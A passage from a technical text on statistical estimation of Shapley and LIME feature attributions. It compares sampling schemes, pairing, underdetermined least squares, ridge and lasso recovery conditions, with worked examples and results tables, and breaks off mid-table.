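Regression is nevertheless the better choice for most purposes. In Chen and colleagues' bounds, the regression's error depends only on the remainder, while the averaging estimator's error depends on the whole response y. If v is additive, the regression is exact once the masks determine the coefficients, but the average still varies from sample to sample. In the four-sentence example, the weighted sum of squares is about seven times as large for the whole response as for the remainder. In Chen and colleagues' experiments, the regression usually had the smaller error on tabular data, and its advantage was larger on image data with 784 and 3,072 features.

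For an absolute error of at most ε in the vector of attributions, with probability 1 − δ, the regression needs m of order

η·log(d/δ) + V/(δε²).

Both constants depend on the ratio of a mask's leverage score to its probability of being drawn. The largest such ratio is η, and V is the sum of squares of the (rescaled) remainder with each mask weighted by its ratio. Chen and colleagues studied a family of sampling distributions in which size s has probability proportional to 1/(s(d − s))^τ. Setting τ = 0 gives leverage sampling, τ = 1 gives KernelSHAP, and τ = 1/2 gives the geometric mean of the two. With 100 features the ratios are as follows:

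| Sampling | Masks that keep 1 or 99 features | Masks that keep 50 |
|---|---|---|
| Leverage scores (τ = 0) | 99 | 99 |
| Geometric mean (τ = 1/2) | 28 | 142 |
| Shapley kernel (τ = 1) | 10 | 259 |

The best choice therefore depends on where the model departs from additivity. If it does so mainly on nearly empty or nearly full masks, KernelSHAP's distribution is better than leverage sampling by up to a factor of order d/log d. In the opposite case, it is worse by at most a factor of order log d. The geometric mean is at most a constant factor worse than leverage sampling and can be better by a factor of √d. Chen and colleagues constructed a model on which the geometric mean is clearly better, but left open whether real models behave that way. In their tests on boosted trees, leverage sampling performed slightly better than the geometric mean and outperformed KernelSHAP's distribution by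 a larger margin. Leverage sampling is a sensible default when nothing is known about the model.

The variance term also yields a rule of thumb for the budget. For leverage sampling with independent masks, the expected squared error is approximately

((d − 1)/m) · γ · Σⱼ cⱼ².

The relative squared error is then at most about γd/m, and doubling the budget halves this bound. As a rough check, the median γ on the Adult data set (census records with 12 features) was 0.40, so the formula gives an error of at most 0.037 at m = 10d. Musco and Witter's version of leverage sampling without pairing had a median error of 0.027 and a mean of 0.043.

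### Two bounds from 2026

Li, Yu and Low (2026) improved the dependence on the failure probability δ from 1/δ to log(1/δ). They showed that order (d/ε²)·log(1/δ) evaluations suffice for an absolute error of ε, using memory proportional to d, while a regression needs memory proportional to d². The result also holds for Banzhaf values and their weighted forms. It requires the outputs to stay within a fixed range however many features there are, and it applies only to averaging estimators, not to least-squares fits. Their algorithm, Adalina, subtracts the running mean of the outputs from each output, which reduces the variance without changing the target. For Shapley values, they found that the older unbiased version of KernelSHAP could do significantly better than Adalina, so someone who is able to solve a regression has little reason to switch.

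Their theorem gives explicit constants, so we can calculate how many evaluations it requires. For 100 features, outputs between −1 and 1, an error of 0.1 and a failure probability of 5%, the number is about 1.2 million. Experiments reach useful accuracy with about a thousand. Such bounds are good for comparing methods and showing how the required number of evaluations grows, but they are too loose for choosing m.

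In *First-Order Efficiency for Probabilistic Value Estimation via A Statistical Viewpoint*, Liu, Lee and colleagues (2026) found that averaging estimators and regressions have the same leading error term once the sample is reasonably large. This term is (variance)/m, where the variance depends only on the sampling probabilities and on the difference between v and a surrogate. For KernelSHAP and Leverage SHAP, the surrogate is the best additive fit. The leading term dominates once m is of order d·log⁴d for KernelSHAP and d·log²d for Leverage SHAP. These thresholds require bounded outputs, independently drawn masks, a variance that grows in proportion to d, and a small ridge penalty to keep the fit stable when the sampled design is deficient.

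In this analysis, the two ways to reduce the error at a given budget are to sample better or to use a surrogate closer to v, such as one with products of features. Liu and colleagues' estimator does both. It uses a pilot sample to choose the sampling probabilities, draws new masks with them, and then picks the surrogate that minimizes the estimated leading error. They report lower errors than existing methods across several kinds of attribution.

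### Paired sampling

Paired sampling evaluates each sampled mask together with its complement. Its effect is easiest to see after subtracting the equal share, because the complement's row is then exactly −x(z). The two squared errors in a pair combine into

2·[(y(z) − y(complement))/2 − x(z)·c]² + a term without c.

The fit therefore depends only on half the difference between the two responses, and any part they share cancels. For example, the product of two features has a remainder of −1/2 when exactly one of them is present and zero otherwise. If a mask keeps exactly one of the two, so does its complement, so the remainder is the same for both masks and cancels within every pair.

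Mayer and Wüthrich (2025), in *Shapley Values*, proved that paired KernelSHAP is exact for any value function without interactions of three or more features, as soon as the design has its full rank of d − 1. This takes d − 1 suitable pairs plus the full and empty masks, or 2d evaluations in total. In the four-sentence example, eight evaluations are enough. Pair each of the masks that keep only sentence 1, 2 or 3 with its complement. Each pair gives one equation,

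bⱼ = ½·[v(only j) − v(none) + v(all) − v(all but j)],

which yields ½(2 + 3.2) = 2.6 for sentence 1, 0 for sentence 2 and ½(0.5 + 1.7) = 1.1 for sentence 3. The sum constraint then gives 0 for sentence 4. These are the exact Shapley values, while the six unpaired masks used earlier gave sentence 4 a coefficient of 0.60.

The exactness disappears for all features once the model has a three-way interaction. Mayer and Wüthrich used an example with five features, where the first two interact only with each other and the other three interact freely. After 100 random pairs, KernelSHAP's estimate for the first feature was −0.859, while the exact value is −0.815. Permutation sampling, which adds the features one at a time in a random order and then in the reverse order, gives exact values for the first two features after one pair of orders. But each pair of orders takes about 2d evaluations, while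 a KernelSHAP pair takes two, and in their ten-feature example KernelSHAP was more accurate for the same number of evaluations.

Mayer and Wüthrich also proved that pairing never increases the limiting variance, but they compared n pairs with n single masks, which gives pairing twice as many model evaluations. With equal numbers of evaluations, whether pairing reduces the error depends on the model. The odd part of the remainder is the part that changes sign between a mask and its complement. For leverage sampling, it follows from the variance term that pairing multiplies the expected squared error by twice the odd part's share of R. In the example with the triple product, R is 90 and the odd part contributes 9, so pairing cuts the expected squared error by a factor of five.

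Pairing can also increase the error. Suppose the output is 1 if at least two of three sentences are present and 0 otherwise. The complement's output is then always one minus the mask's own, so evaluating it adds no information, and pairing doubles the error for the same budget. Similarly, Li and colleagues proved that pairing is guaranteed to help averaging estimators if v never changes sign, but can hurt them if it does. For regression, the remainder matters rather than v itself. Musco and Witter found that pairing reduced the error of Leverage SHAP by a factor of roughly four or more at every budget they tried, so it should be the default.

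### Sampling without replacement

When d is small, independent draws soon repeat masks, and a repeated mask adds no information. In Mayer and Wüthrich's five-feature example, there are only 15 pairs apart from the full and empty masks. Evaluating each pair once would have given the exact answer, but 100 random pairs left an error of 0.044.

Leverage SHAP avoids repeats by including each pair independently, with a probability that depends on the size of its masks and never exceeds 1. In effect, this spreads the budget evenly over the sizes until a size runs out of masks. With 8 features and 80 evaluations, the fit uses all 16 masks that keep one or seven features and about 12 masks of each other size. With 101 features and 1,010 evaluations, it uses about 10 masks of each size, and sampling with replacement would have repeated hardly any of them. Accordingly, Musco and Witter found that sampling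 without replacement made little difference on large problems. On small ones it reduced the error, typically by a factor of about two, and by more as m approached 2^d.

Their theorem covers pairing and this form of sampling, but not the exact code they released. The code fixes the number of masks of each size in advance, so the draws are not independent. They expect the guarantee to hold for the code too, and the two versions performed about equally well in their tests. Chen and colleagues' theorem covers sampling with and without replacement but not pairing, which they used only in their experiments.

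### Accuracy at ten evaluations per feature

Musco and Witter compared the methods on eight data sets from the SHAP library. For each data set, they trained a boosted-tree model with 100 trees of depth four, because a specialized algorithm can compute exact Shapley values for trees. They explained randomly chosen predictions in 100 runs per setting and measured the relative squared error, Σ(b̂ⱼ − φⱼ)²/Σφⱼ². The table gives the medians at m = 10d for three data sets. Communities contains crime statistics for US communities and has the most features, 101. NHANES is a national health survey.

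| Estimator | Communities | NHANES | Adult |
|---|---|---|---|
| KernelSHAP, plain | 0.088 | 0.038 | 0.041 |
| Leverage sampling without pairing | 0.051 | 0.023 | 0.027 |
| KernelSHAP with pairing | 0.018 | 0.0041 | 0.0016 |
| KernelSHAP as in the SHAP library | 0.016 | 0.0041 | 0.0049 |
| Permutation sampling in the SHAP library | 0.017 | 0.0028 | 0.0029 |
| Leverage SHAP | 0.009 | 0.0023 | 0.0010 |

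A relative squared error of 0.009 means the error vector is about 10% as long as the vector of Shapley values. For plain KernelSHAP on Communities, it is 30% as long. Even with Leverage SHAP, a quarter of the runs on that data set had errors of 15% or more, which is enough to reorder features with similar attributions.

Most of the improvement over plain KernelSHAP comes from pairing. On Communities, pairing alone cuts the median error by a factor of five, and leverage sampling then roughly halves it again. The library's version already includes pairing and a form of sampling without replacement, so switching from it to leverage sampling reduces the error less than switching from plain KernelSHAP does. Musco and Witter report an average reduction of 50% over all data sets and budgets from 5d to 160d. The small data sets raise this average considerably, and the reduction on Communities and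 NHANES was between 25% and 47%.

They also added random noise to the outputs, as happens when v averages over a limited number of background rows. Leverage SHAP still performed better than the other methods at low and moderate noise, but all the methods performed about equally well once the noise dominated. At that point, using evaluations to average over more background rows per mask helps more than improving the sampling scheme.

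Boosted trees of limited depth suit all these methods because high-order interactions are rare in them. The ranking of the methods probably also holds for neural networks, since it follows from the structure of the regression, but the error levels may differ.

### A recommended procedure

For Shapley values with a budget of several times d, the following steps combine what has worked best:

1. Evaluate the full and empty masks to get Δ. If the budget reaches 2^d, evaluate everything and stop sampling.
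2. Plan for about 10d evaluations, and more if the model is likely to have strong interactions. Treat 2d as the bare minimum, since random pairs may fall short of full rank there.
3. Divide the budget evenly over the sizes 1 to d − 1. Where a size has fewer masks than its portion, take them all and spread the surplus over the other sizes. Draw without repeats, and add the complement of every mask.
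4. Compute y(z) and x(z) for each mask and give it the weight 1/(s(d − s)·mₛ), where mₛ is the number of evaluated masks that keep s features. This formula remains correct for sizes that one has evaluated completely.
5. Solve the weighted least-squares problem without a penalty, using a routine that returns the minimum-norm solution, and add Δ/d to every coefficient. Confirm that the design has rank d − 1. If it doesn't, draw more pairs.
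6. Estimate the error before reading the ranking. Chen and colleagues suggest comparing the estimate from a small budget with one from a much larger budget, whose own error is negligible by comparison. When evaluations are too expensive for that, split the pairs into two random halves and fit each separately. Since the squared error shrinks as 1/m, the error of the full fit is about half the distance between the two results. If that distance is large enough to change the order of the features one cares about, double the budget and repeat the fit with the old and new masks together.

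## Least squares with fewer evaluations than features

Default budgets seldom fall below the number of features, d. Seldon's *KernelSHAP*, the manual of an open-source implementation, gives a default of 2d + 2,048 evaluations, and the LIME package draws 1,000 masks for an image and 5,000 for a text. The budget drops below d mainly with long prompts and models that take a lot of compute to run. In that case, least-squares software usually still returns a full list of coefficients, with no warning that the masks did not determine them uniquely.

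### Different attributions for the same outputs

Take three features and an additive value function with v(none) = 0, and evaluate only two masks. Keeping features 1 and 2 gives an output of 3, and keeping features 2 and 3 also gives 3. The data then require b₁ + b₂ = 3 and b₂ + b₃ = 3, and many attributions satisfy both equations:

| Attribution | Features 1 and 2 kept | Features 2 and 3 kept | Only feature 1 kept (not evaluated) |
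|---|---|---|---|
| (0, 3, 0) | 3 | 3 | 0 |
| (3, 0, 3) | 3 | 3 | 3 |
| (1, 2, 1) | 3 | 3 | 1 |

In the first row, only feature 2 has a nonzero coefficient, and in the second, its coefficient is zero. Adding any multiple of (1, −1, 1) to a solution gives another solution, because that vector's dot product with each mask is zero. *Mathematical theory of deep learning* (2024) makes the same point for least squares in general, that infinitely many coefficient vectors have zero error when there are more unknowns than conditions.

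The same thing happens for every d and every m below d. Some nonzero vector u satisfies z·u = 0 for every evaluated mask z, so b and b + tu give identical outputs for any number t, and the error can be arbitrarily large. Choosing each mask based on earlier outputs doesn't help. If the first d − 1 outputs are all zero, v may be zero everywhere, or it may equal z·u for a nonzero vector u orthogonal to those masks. No method can therefore guarantee recovery without an assumption about v beyond additivity. The usual assumption is sparsity, which the lasso exploits.

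### The minimum-norm solution

When several coefficient vectors fit equally well, NumPy's standard least-squares routine returns the one with the smallest sum of squared coefficients, which in the example is (1, 2, 1). Gradient descent started near zero selects the same solution, as *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) notes. This minimum-norm solution is orthogonal to every direction that the data do not determine, here (1, −1, 1). If the true coefficients are (0, 3, 0), the fit reduces feature 2's coefficient to 2 and gives each of the two idle features a coefficient of 1. If they are (3, 0, 3), the fit gives the largest coefficient to feature 2, which has no effect.

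The two thirds is m/d, which is the average share for random masks. If we code kept features as +1 and removed ones as −1 and leave out the intercept, the minimum-norm estimate is Πb, where Π is the matrix that projects onto the space spanned by the m masks. (This coding halves every coefficient, which doesn't affect the ratios.) The diagonal entries of Π sum to m. Random masks treat all d features alike, so each entry averages m/d, and each feature's estimated coefficient is on average that share of its true coefficient.

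With d = 100 and m = 32, a single true coefficient of 10 is estimated at about 3.2, and the other 99 features get small nonzero estimates. Their size follows from Π, in which the squares of the entries in any column add up to that column's diagonal entry, here about 0.32. The square of the diagonal entry is about 0.10, which leaves 0.22 for the other 99 entries, or a typical size of 0.047 each. With a true coefficient of 10, the other estimates therefore scatter around zero by about 0.47. The one real feature still stands out clearly, at about a third of its true size.

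When ten of the 100 features have a true coefficient of 10 and the rest have zero, the estimates for those ten still average 3.2, but each estimate now has a standard deviation of about 1.5. Typically, one or two of the 90 zero-coefficient features will have estimates above 3.2, while about half of the ten nonzero features will have estimates below it. If the errors are roughly normal, only six or seven of the ten largest estimates belong to features with nonzero coefficients. The fit still reproduces all 32 outputs exactly, so a perfect fit to the sampled masks is not evidence that the attribution is good.

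Harris (2018), in *lstsq underdetermined behaviour*, a thread on NumPy's mailing list, called the minimum-norm solution pretty useless in practice because it depends on how the columns are scaled. This objection is weaker for masks, since every feature is coded the same way. But the solution also depends on the choice of features, and splitting one sentence into two halves changes which solution has the smallest norm.

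### The default under the sum constraint

For Shapley values, the regression described earlier first gives every feature an equal share of Δ = v(all) − v(none) and then fits the departures from that share. The minimum-norm rule sets to zero any part of these departures that the masks don't determine, so the default is an equal share. Suppose Δ = 6 for three features, and the only other evaluation is that features 1 and 2 together give 3. Feature 3 must then get 3. The evaluations don't distinguish features 1 and 2, so the fit splits their total equally and returns (1.5, 1.5, 3).

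This result depends on how the software imposes the constraint. Lundberg and Lee suggested eliminating an unknown before fitting. Eliminating b₁ and then taking the minimum-norm solution for the remaining coefficients sets b₂ to zero and gives (3, 0, 3). Eliminating b₂ instead gives (0, 3, 3). The order of the columns can therefore determine which feature gets the credit. The equal-share version is preferable because it at least treats the features alike.

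Paired sampling is also a poor choice at these budgets. If v is additive, the complement of a mask adds no information beyond what the mask and Δ already give. With 100 features, 32 unpaired masks preserve about 32/99 of each effect's departure from the equal share, while 16 pairs preserve 16/99. If one feature has an effect of 10 and the others have none, its estimate is therefore near 3.3 with unpaired masks and 1.7 with pairs.

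### Why the error peaks near m = d

One would expect the error to fall steadily as the budget grows. With a non-additive remainder it doesn't. Belkin, Hsu and Xu (2019), in *Two models of double descent for weak features*, derived the exact expected error for a design with independent standard normal entries and random noise of variance σ². In terms of the coefficients, the total squared error is

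σ²·d/(m − d − 1) for m ≥ d + 2, and

(1 − m/d)·Σⱼ bⱼ² + σ²·m/(d − m − 1) for m ≤ d − 2.

In between, it is infinite. For d = 100 and a non-additive remainder with variance σ², the first formula gives about 11σ² at m = 110, σ² at m = 200 and 0.1σ² at m = 1,000. Coin-flip masks in the ±1 coding have the same mean and variance as the normal entries, but the remainder is not independent noise, so the formulas are only a guide to the size of the error. Hastie, Montanari and colleagues (2019), in *Surprises in High-Dimensional Ridgeless Least Squares Interpolation*, found the same kind of peak for a wider class of designs with independent entries, including ±1 masks.

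At m = d, the fit has just enough coefficients to match every output exactly, including the remainder. Some combinations of coefficients hardly change any of the sampled outputs, so matching even a small remainder can require very large coefficients. With far fewer masks, many choices of coefficients fit exactly, and the smallest need not be large. The fit can no longer match the remainder when there are far more masks than features, so it averages over it.

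The table shows the total squared error for d = 100 as a fraction of Σbⱼ², assuming σ² = 0.2 Σbⱼ². Reporting zero for every feature would give a value of 1.

| Budget m | Lost signal | Leaked remainder | Least squares, total | Ridge with the best λ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 32 | 0.68 | 0.10 | 0.78 | 0.75 |
| 55 | 0.45 | 0.25 | 0.70 | 0.59 |
| 90 | 0.10 | 2.00 | 2.10 | 0.40 |
| 110 | 0 | 2.22 | 2.22 | 0.32 |
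| 130 | 0 | 0.69 | 0.69 | 0.26 |
| 200 | 0 | 0.20 | 0.20 | 0.15 |
| 1,000 | 0 | 0.02 | 0.02 | 0.02 |

Under these assumptions, someone with 110 evaluations would get a lower error by discarding half of them than by running plain least squares on all of them. Having slightly more masks than features is therefore not enough to avoid the peak in error. With paired sampling, each pair gives only one equation for the coefficients, so the peak moves to about m = 2d.

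### Ridge as a smoothed version

Ridge removes the peak by shrinking the combinations of coefficients that the masks measure poorly. If a combination has a total sum of squares q in the design, ridge multiplies its least-squares value by q/(q + λ). This keeps small the combinations that would otherwise have become very large, while hardly changing the well-measured ones. As λ approaches zero, the ridge solution approaches the minimum-norm solution. In the two-mask example, the ridge solution is 3/(3 + λ) times (1, 2, 1).

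The last column of the table uses the penalty that minimizes the expected error under the large-d formula. In the ±1 coding, this penalty is λ = dσ²/Σbⱼ², or 20 at every budget here. *Ridge Regularization* (2020) likewise shows the error staying fairly flat under optimal tuning while the minimum-norm error peaks. But a user doesn't know σ² or Σbⱼ², and even the best λ only lowers the error at m = 32 from 0.78 to 0.75, because ridge limits the leaked remainder but can't recover signal that the masks didn't measure.

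A penalty can pull estimates toward values other than zero. *MASS* (Liu, Noroozi and Madhow, 2026), a method for training language models on partly masked solutions, estimates Shapley values for the spans of a solution from a few masks. To stabilize the fit when there are fewer masks than spans, it penalizes the squared distance between the new estimates and a running average of earlier ones. Where the current masks don't determine the estimates, the penalty keeps them close to their earlier values. This makes sense when the same input recurs, as in training, but the first explanation of an input has no earlier estimates to use.

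### Small weights and the effective number of evaluations

A fit can have too little data even when m is well above d, because masks with tiny weights barely affect it. A common measure of the effective number of evaluations is (Σwᵢ)²/Σwᵢ², which equals m if all weights are equal and is close to 1 if a single mask dominates. With a penalty, the absolute size of the weights also matters. Dividing all weights by 1,000 leaves the least-squares solution unchanged, but has the same effect on ridge as multiplying λ by 1,000.

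Tan, Tian and Li (2023), in *GLIME*, blame this mechanism for LIME's instability on images. They argue that LIME's weights are so small at the default width of 0.25 that the penalty dominates and pushes the coefficients toward zero. Their formula for the weight is exp(−r/σ²), where r is the number of removed features and σ is now the kernel width. The LIME package instead uses the cosine-distance formula given earlier. For a typical mask, with half the features removed, the two are very far apart:

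| Weight formula | d = 20 | d = 40 | d = 100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| LIME package, width 0.25 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| GLIME's formula, width 0.25 | 3 × 10⁻⁷⁰ | 10⁻¹³⁹ | 4 × 10⁻³⁴⁸ |
| GLIME's formula, width 5 | 0.67 | 0.45 | 0.14 |

The last entry in the middle row is so small that double-precision arithmetic rounds it to zero. Under the package's formula, by contrast, 1,000 coin-flip masks of 100 superpixels have an effective number of about 970. Garreau and Mardaoui therefore treat the package's default penalty of λ = 1 as negligible at 1,000 masks and about 100 superpixels. With a typical weight of 0.5, the penalty shrinks the coefficients by less than 1%.

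GLIME's diagnosis is therefore correct for the formula it analyzes but does not describe the package's default for images. In GLIME's experiments, ten runs of LIME at width 0.25 agreed poorly even with more than 2,000 masks. The average overlap between their lists of the top 20 superpixels, measured as shared entries divided by all entries, was about 0.4. Setting all weights to 1 made the lists more stable. The package's weights hardly vary, so this change should have made little difference if the experiments had used them. The experiments therefore probably used the steep formula. At width 5, where the typical weight is close to the package's, Tan and colleagues found that the penalty does not dominate.

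Their remedy is to build the weights into the sampling. Each feature stays with probability 1/(1 + exp(−1/σ²)), and the regression weights all masks equally. The principle is sound, but at width σ = 0.25 the chance of removing a given feature is about one in nine million. A sample of 400 masks with 100 features would almost certainly consist of 400 copies of the full input. A fit to that sample would be repeatable but contain no information about the features, so stability at that width is not evidence of a good explanation.

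The problem does occur in software that measures distance differently. DEEL, a research project that publishes its own LIME implementation, uses Euclidean distance by default and warns that a kernel width badly matched to the input size makes all the weights close to zero. The implementation's default budget of 150 masks is also close to the error peak for an image with 100 to 150 segments.

Corrections for uneven sampling can have the same effect. In *Using Stratified Sampling to Improve LIME Image Explanations*, Rashid, Amparore and colleagues (2024) ran LIME with 1,000 masks on a photograph of a hyena, cut into 50, 100, 150 or 200 superpixels. As the number of superpixels grew, the coefficients became smaller and more alike. They traced this to the model's outputs, which fell into a narrow range when nearly every mask removed about half the image. Sampling error is unlikely to be the whole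 explanation, since they averaged over ten runs. Smaller superpixels also naturally have smaller effects.

Rashid and colleagues propose drawing every mask size equally often and multiplying each weight by a factor that restores the original target. Their experiments favor the method, but the factor is almost zero for the nearly full and nearly empty masks that the method was meant to include. Ignoring the LIME kernel, the effective number of evaluations out of 1,000 is about 175 with 100 superpixels and about 125 with 200, which is fewer than the number of features. Masks of unusual sizes help only if the target gives them substantial weight, as the Shapley value does.

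### Preselecting features in long prompts

When each word in a long document is a feature, d far exceeds any practical number of evaluations. The motivating example in *Focus-LIME* is a contract of 6,000 words. With 1,000 masks, a minimum-norm fit would preserve about a sixth of each word's effect and spread the rest over the other words. *Focus-LIME* calls the result "attribution dilution", where the sampling variance grows until one can't distinguish the attributions from noise.

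The proposed remedy is to reduce d before evaluating the target model. The procedure first applies LIME to a proxy model that needs less compute, using large units such as paragraphs as features. It keeps the highest-scoring units, splits them into sentences, and repeats until the remaining text is short enough. It then evaluates the target model on masks that switch only the remaining words on and off and leave all other text in place.

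The tests used yes/no questions about legal contracts (CUAD) and scientific papers (Qasper), with GPT-4o and DeepSeek V3 as target models. The score was the average drop in the probability of the model's answer after deleting the 1 to 100 words with the highest attributions. *Focus-LIME* scored about 0.5 on the contracts and 0.28 on the papers, while plain LIME with 1,000 masks scored 0 on both.

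Narrowing the text with the target model itself worked about as well as narrowing it with the proxy, scoring 0.489 against 0.481 for GPT-4o on the contracts. The improvement therefore comes from having fewer features, and the proxy only makes the selection cheaper. Explaining the proxy alone, with 10,000 masks over the whole document, also scored 0. The example contract has only 6,000 words, fewer than the number of masks, so having too few equations may not be the only problem. Removing half the words at random can destroy the relevant clause in nearly every mask, and then even the target attribution of each word is small.

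The gain was smaller on movie reviews averaging 228 words, where narrowing the set of features improved the score by 11.4% on average and by 32.2% when only the top ten words were deleted.

Preselection also assumes that v does not depend on the discarded text. If the proxy drops a paragraph that the target model relies on, the final fit cannot recover it. The attributions being estimated also change, because the discarded text is now present in every mask. Suppose a contract names the governing law in two clauses and the selection keeps only one. Deleting that clause may leave the answer unchanged, so its words get attributions near zero even though the model uses them.

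## How the lasso recovers sparse attributions, and how many evaluations it needs

The minimum-norm rule spreads one feature's effect over many others because it penalizes squares. If only a few features matter, penalizing absolute values instead removes most of this spreading, and the number of masks needed can then fall well below d. How far it falls depends on how the masks are drawn and on how large the real effects are relative to the non-additive remainder.

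### Why an absolute-value penalty produces zeros

In the earlier example with three features, the two evaluated masks required b₁ + b₂ = 3 and b₂ + b₃ = 3. The solutions are (a, 3 − a, a). Their sum of squares, 2a² + (3 − a)², is smallest at a = 1, which gives the minimum-norm solution (1, 2, 1). Their sum of absolute values is 3 + a for a between 0 and 3 and more than 3 outside that range, so it is smallest at a = 0. A lasso with a very small penalty therefore returns (0, 3, 0).

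The solutions form a straight line in three-dimensional space. We can grow a shape centered at zero until it touches this line. The vectors with a given sum of squares form a sphere, which can touch the line anywhere. The vectors with a given sum of absolute values form an octahedron. Its corners lie on the axes, where only one coefficient is nonzero, and its edges lie where one coefficient is zero. These corners and edges stick out, so the octahedron usually touches the line at one of them.

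The lasso returns (0, 3, 0) even if the true coefficients are (3, 0, 3), because the masks give the same outputs in both cases. To see when it is right, take a vector u that the masks cannot detect, meaning that z·u = 0 for every evaluated mask. Adding a small multiple of u to the true coefficients changes the sum of absolute values in two ways. The entries of u on idle features always increase it, by the sum of their sizes. The entries on the features that matter can decrease it, by at most

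|Σ sign(bⱼ)·uⱼ|, summed over the features that matter.

The lasso recovers the true coefficients if the increase is larger than the decrease for every such u. In the example, u = (1, −1, 1). If only feature 2 matters, the increase is 2 and the decrease is at most 1, so the lasso is right. If features 1 and 3 matter, the increase is 1 and the decrease can be as large as 2, so the lasso can be wrong. The lasso therefore works when the undetected directions are spread over many features and few features matter.

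Random masks usually have this property. With 100 features, 32 masks and a single feature whose true coefficient is 10, the minimum-norm estimate of that coefficient was about 3.2. If v is additive, a lasso with a tiny penalty returns exactly 10 for that feature and zero for the other 99, unless another feature was kept in exactly the same masks or in the opposite ones. If each mask keeps each feature with probability 1/2, independently, the chance of that is about one in 20 million.

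A larger penalty also acts as a filter. Take the ±1 coding again, and suppose that the columns are uncorrelated. Moving a coefficient away from zero by a small amount h reduces the squared error by 2m·h times the size of its least-squares value, and costs λh in penalty. The lasso therefore moves every least-squares coefficient toward zero by

t = λ/(2m),

and sets it to zero if it was smaller than t.

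### Conditions for a small error

Guarantees for the lasso rest on conditions that rule out undetectable errors among the vectors that matter for a sparse problem.

Candes and Tao (2004), in *Decoding by Linear Programming*, introduced restricted isometry. In the ±1 coding, the constant δₖ is the smallest number for which

(1 − δₖ)·Σⱼ bⱼ² ≤ (1/m)·Σᵢ (zᵢ·b)² ≤ (1 + δₖ)·Σⱼ bⱼ²

holds for every k-sparse vector b. A small δₖ means that any k columns are nearly orthogonal, even though all d of them cannot be. If δ₂ₖ is below 1, only one k-sparse vector can fit the outputs exactly, because the difference between two such vectors would be 2k-sparse and would have to produce nonzero outputs. Finding that vector could still require a search through all sets of k features. Candes and Tao proved that a slightly stronger condition makes the search unnecessary. If, for example, δₖ + δ₂ₖ + δ₃ₖ is below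 1/4, the exact fit with the smallest sum of absolute values is the true vector, for every k-sparse vector at once.

The theorem guarantees recovery only for extremely sparse vectors. For Gaussian designs with half as many measurements as unknowns, it covers vectors with up to 0.023% of their entries nonzero, so there must be more than 4,000 features before even one can have a nonzero attribution. In the paper's experiments, recovery at the same ratio succeeded with up to about 17% of entries nonzero, and the paper calls its bounds overly pessimistic.

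Restricted isometry covers only exact data and exact sparsity in this form, and it asks for more than the lasso needs. Bickel, Ritov and Tsybakov (2008), in *Simultaneous analysis of Lasso and Dantzig selector*, replaced it with the restricted eigenvalue condition. Let u be the error in the coefficients and S the set of features that matter. With a suitable penalty, the lasso's error is very likely to satisfy

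Σ |uⱼ| over features outside S ≤ 3·Σ |uⱼ| over features in S.

It is enough that the masks can detect errors of this kind. The condition requires a constant κ > 0 such that

(1/m)·Σᵢ (zᵢ·u)² ≥ κ²·Σ uⱼ² over features in S

for all these u and all sets S of at most k features. *Restricted Eigenvalue Conditions on Subgaussian Random Matrices* (2009) counts this among the weakest conditions in the literature.

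A slightly stronger version, with the k largest entries of u outside S added on the right, bounds the length of the error vector. Suppose that v is a k-sparse additive function plus independent Gaussian noise with standard deviation σ. With t = 4σ·√(ln d/m), the theorem of Bickel and colleagues gives

√(Σⱼ (b̂ⱼ − bⱼ)²) ≤ (64/κ²)·σ·√(k·ln d/m)

with probability at least 1 − 1/d. The total absolute error has the same form, with k outside the square root.

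The useful part of the bound is its rate, σ·√(k·ln d/m). Someone who knew the k features in advance could run least squares on them alone, with an error of about σ·√(k/m). Not knowing them multiplies the error by √(ln d), which is 2.1 for 98 features and only 3.0 for 10,000. Adding idle features therefore raises the error only slightly, whereas quadrupling k doubles it. The bound's constant, however, is too large to be useful for planning. With 98 features and five effects of size σ, the bound falls below the error of reporting zero for every feature only after almost 19,000 masks, even in the ideal case of κ = 1.

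### Selecting the right features

A small error does not mean that the lasso picks out exactly the features that matter. Support recovery needs a different condition, which Zhao and Yu (2006), in *On Model Selection Consistency of Lasso*, named irrepresentability. Regress the column of an idle feature on the columns of the features that matter, and call the resulting coefficients aₗ. The condition is

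|Σₗ aₗ·sign(bₗ)| ≤ 1 − η for every idle feature,

where the sum runs over the features that matter and η > 0 is the margin. It depends on the signs of the true effects but not on their sizes.

The condition follows from how the lasso shrinks coefficients. Suppose there is no noise and the lasso has selected exactly the right features. Because it has shrunk their coefficients, part of their effect remains in the residual. The average product of each selected column with this residual has size t and the same sign as the column's coefficient. If an idle column resembles a combination of the selected columns, its average product with the residual is t·Σₗ aₗ·sign(bₗ). When the size of this number exceeds t, adding the idle feature improves the fit by more than it adds to the penalty, so the lasso selects it. The factor t cancels from this comparison, so no value of λ prevents the wrong selection.

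Zhao and Yu illustrated this with 1,000 observations of three variables. The third was idle but equal to two thirds of the first plus two thirds of the second, plus some independent variation. When the true coefficients of the first two were 2 and 3, the sum was 4/3, and the lasso selected the idle variable first and never dropped it. When they were −2 and 3, the sum was zero and the lasso selected the right pair.

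For a fixed number of features, Zhao and Yu proved that the chance of recovering all the signs approaches 1 as m grows if the condition holds and, apart from a borderline case, does not if it fails. Wainwright (2009), in *Sharp Thresholds for High-Dimensional and Noisy Sparsity Recovery*, showed that with symmetric noise this chance is at most one half if the condition is violated, however many observations there are. The size of the margin η also matters. Zhao and Yu ran the lasso 1,000 times on each of 100 random designs with 32 variables, five of them relevant, and 100 observations. The lasso found the right model almost always when η was above 0.2 and hardly ever when it was below −0.3. Only 33 of the 100 designs had a positive margin.

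For most attributions, keeping the coefficient errors small is more useful than recovering the exact support, because a spurious coefficient of 0.02 is negligible next to real ones of 1 or 2. Exact support matters when the list of selected features is itself the explanation, such as a list of the sentences that a model's answer relied on.

### How many masks the lasso needs

Uniform masks have uncorrelated columns, so over all 2^d masks every aₗ is zero and η equals 1. In a sample of m masks, chance correlations reduce this margin. For each idle feature, the sum Σₗ aₗ·sign(bₗ) scatters around zero with a standard deviation of about √(k/(m − k − 1)). The largest of d − k such sums is about √(2·ln(d − k)) times as big. The margin is used up when this largest sum reaches 1, which happens at

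m ≈ 2k·ln(d − k) + k + 1.

Wainwright proved that this is the threshold for Gaussian designs with uncorrelated columns. In large problems, the lasso with a suitable penalty recovers the signs almost surely if m is above the threshold by any fixed percentage, provided that the effects are large enough. Below it by any fixed percentage, the lasso almost surely fails with every penalty. The proof does not cover ±1 entries, but these have the same means and correlations, and sums of many of them are close to normal, so the formula should be a good guide for uniform masks. It gives the following numbers:

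| Features that matter | d = 98 | d = 1,000 | d = 10,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
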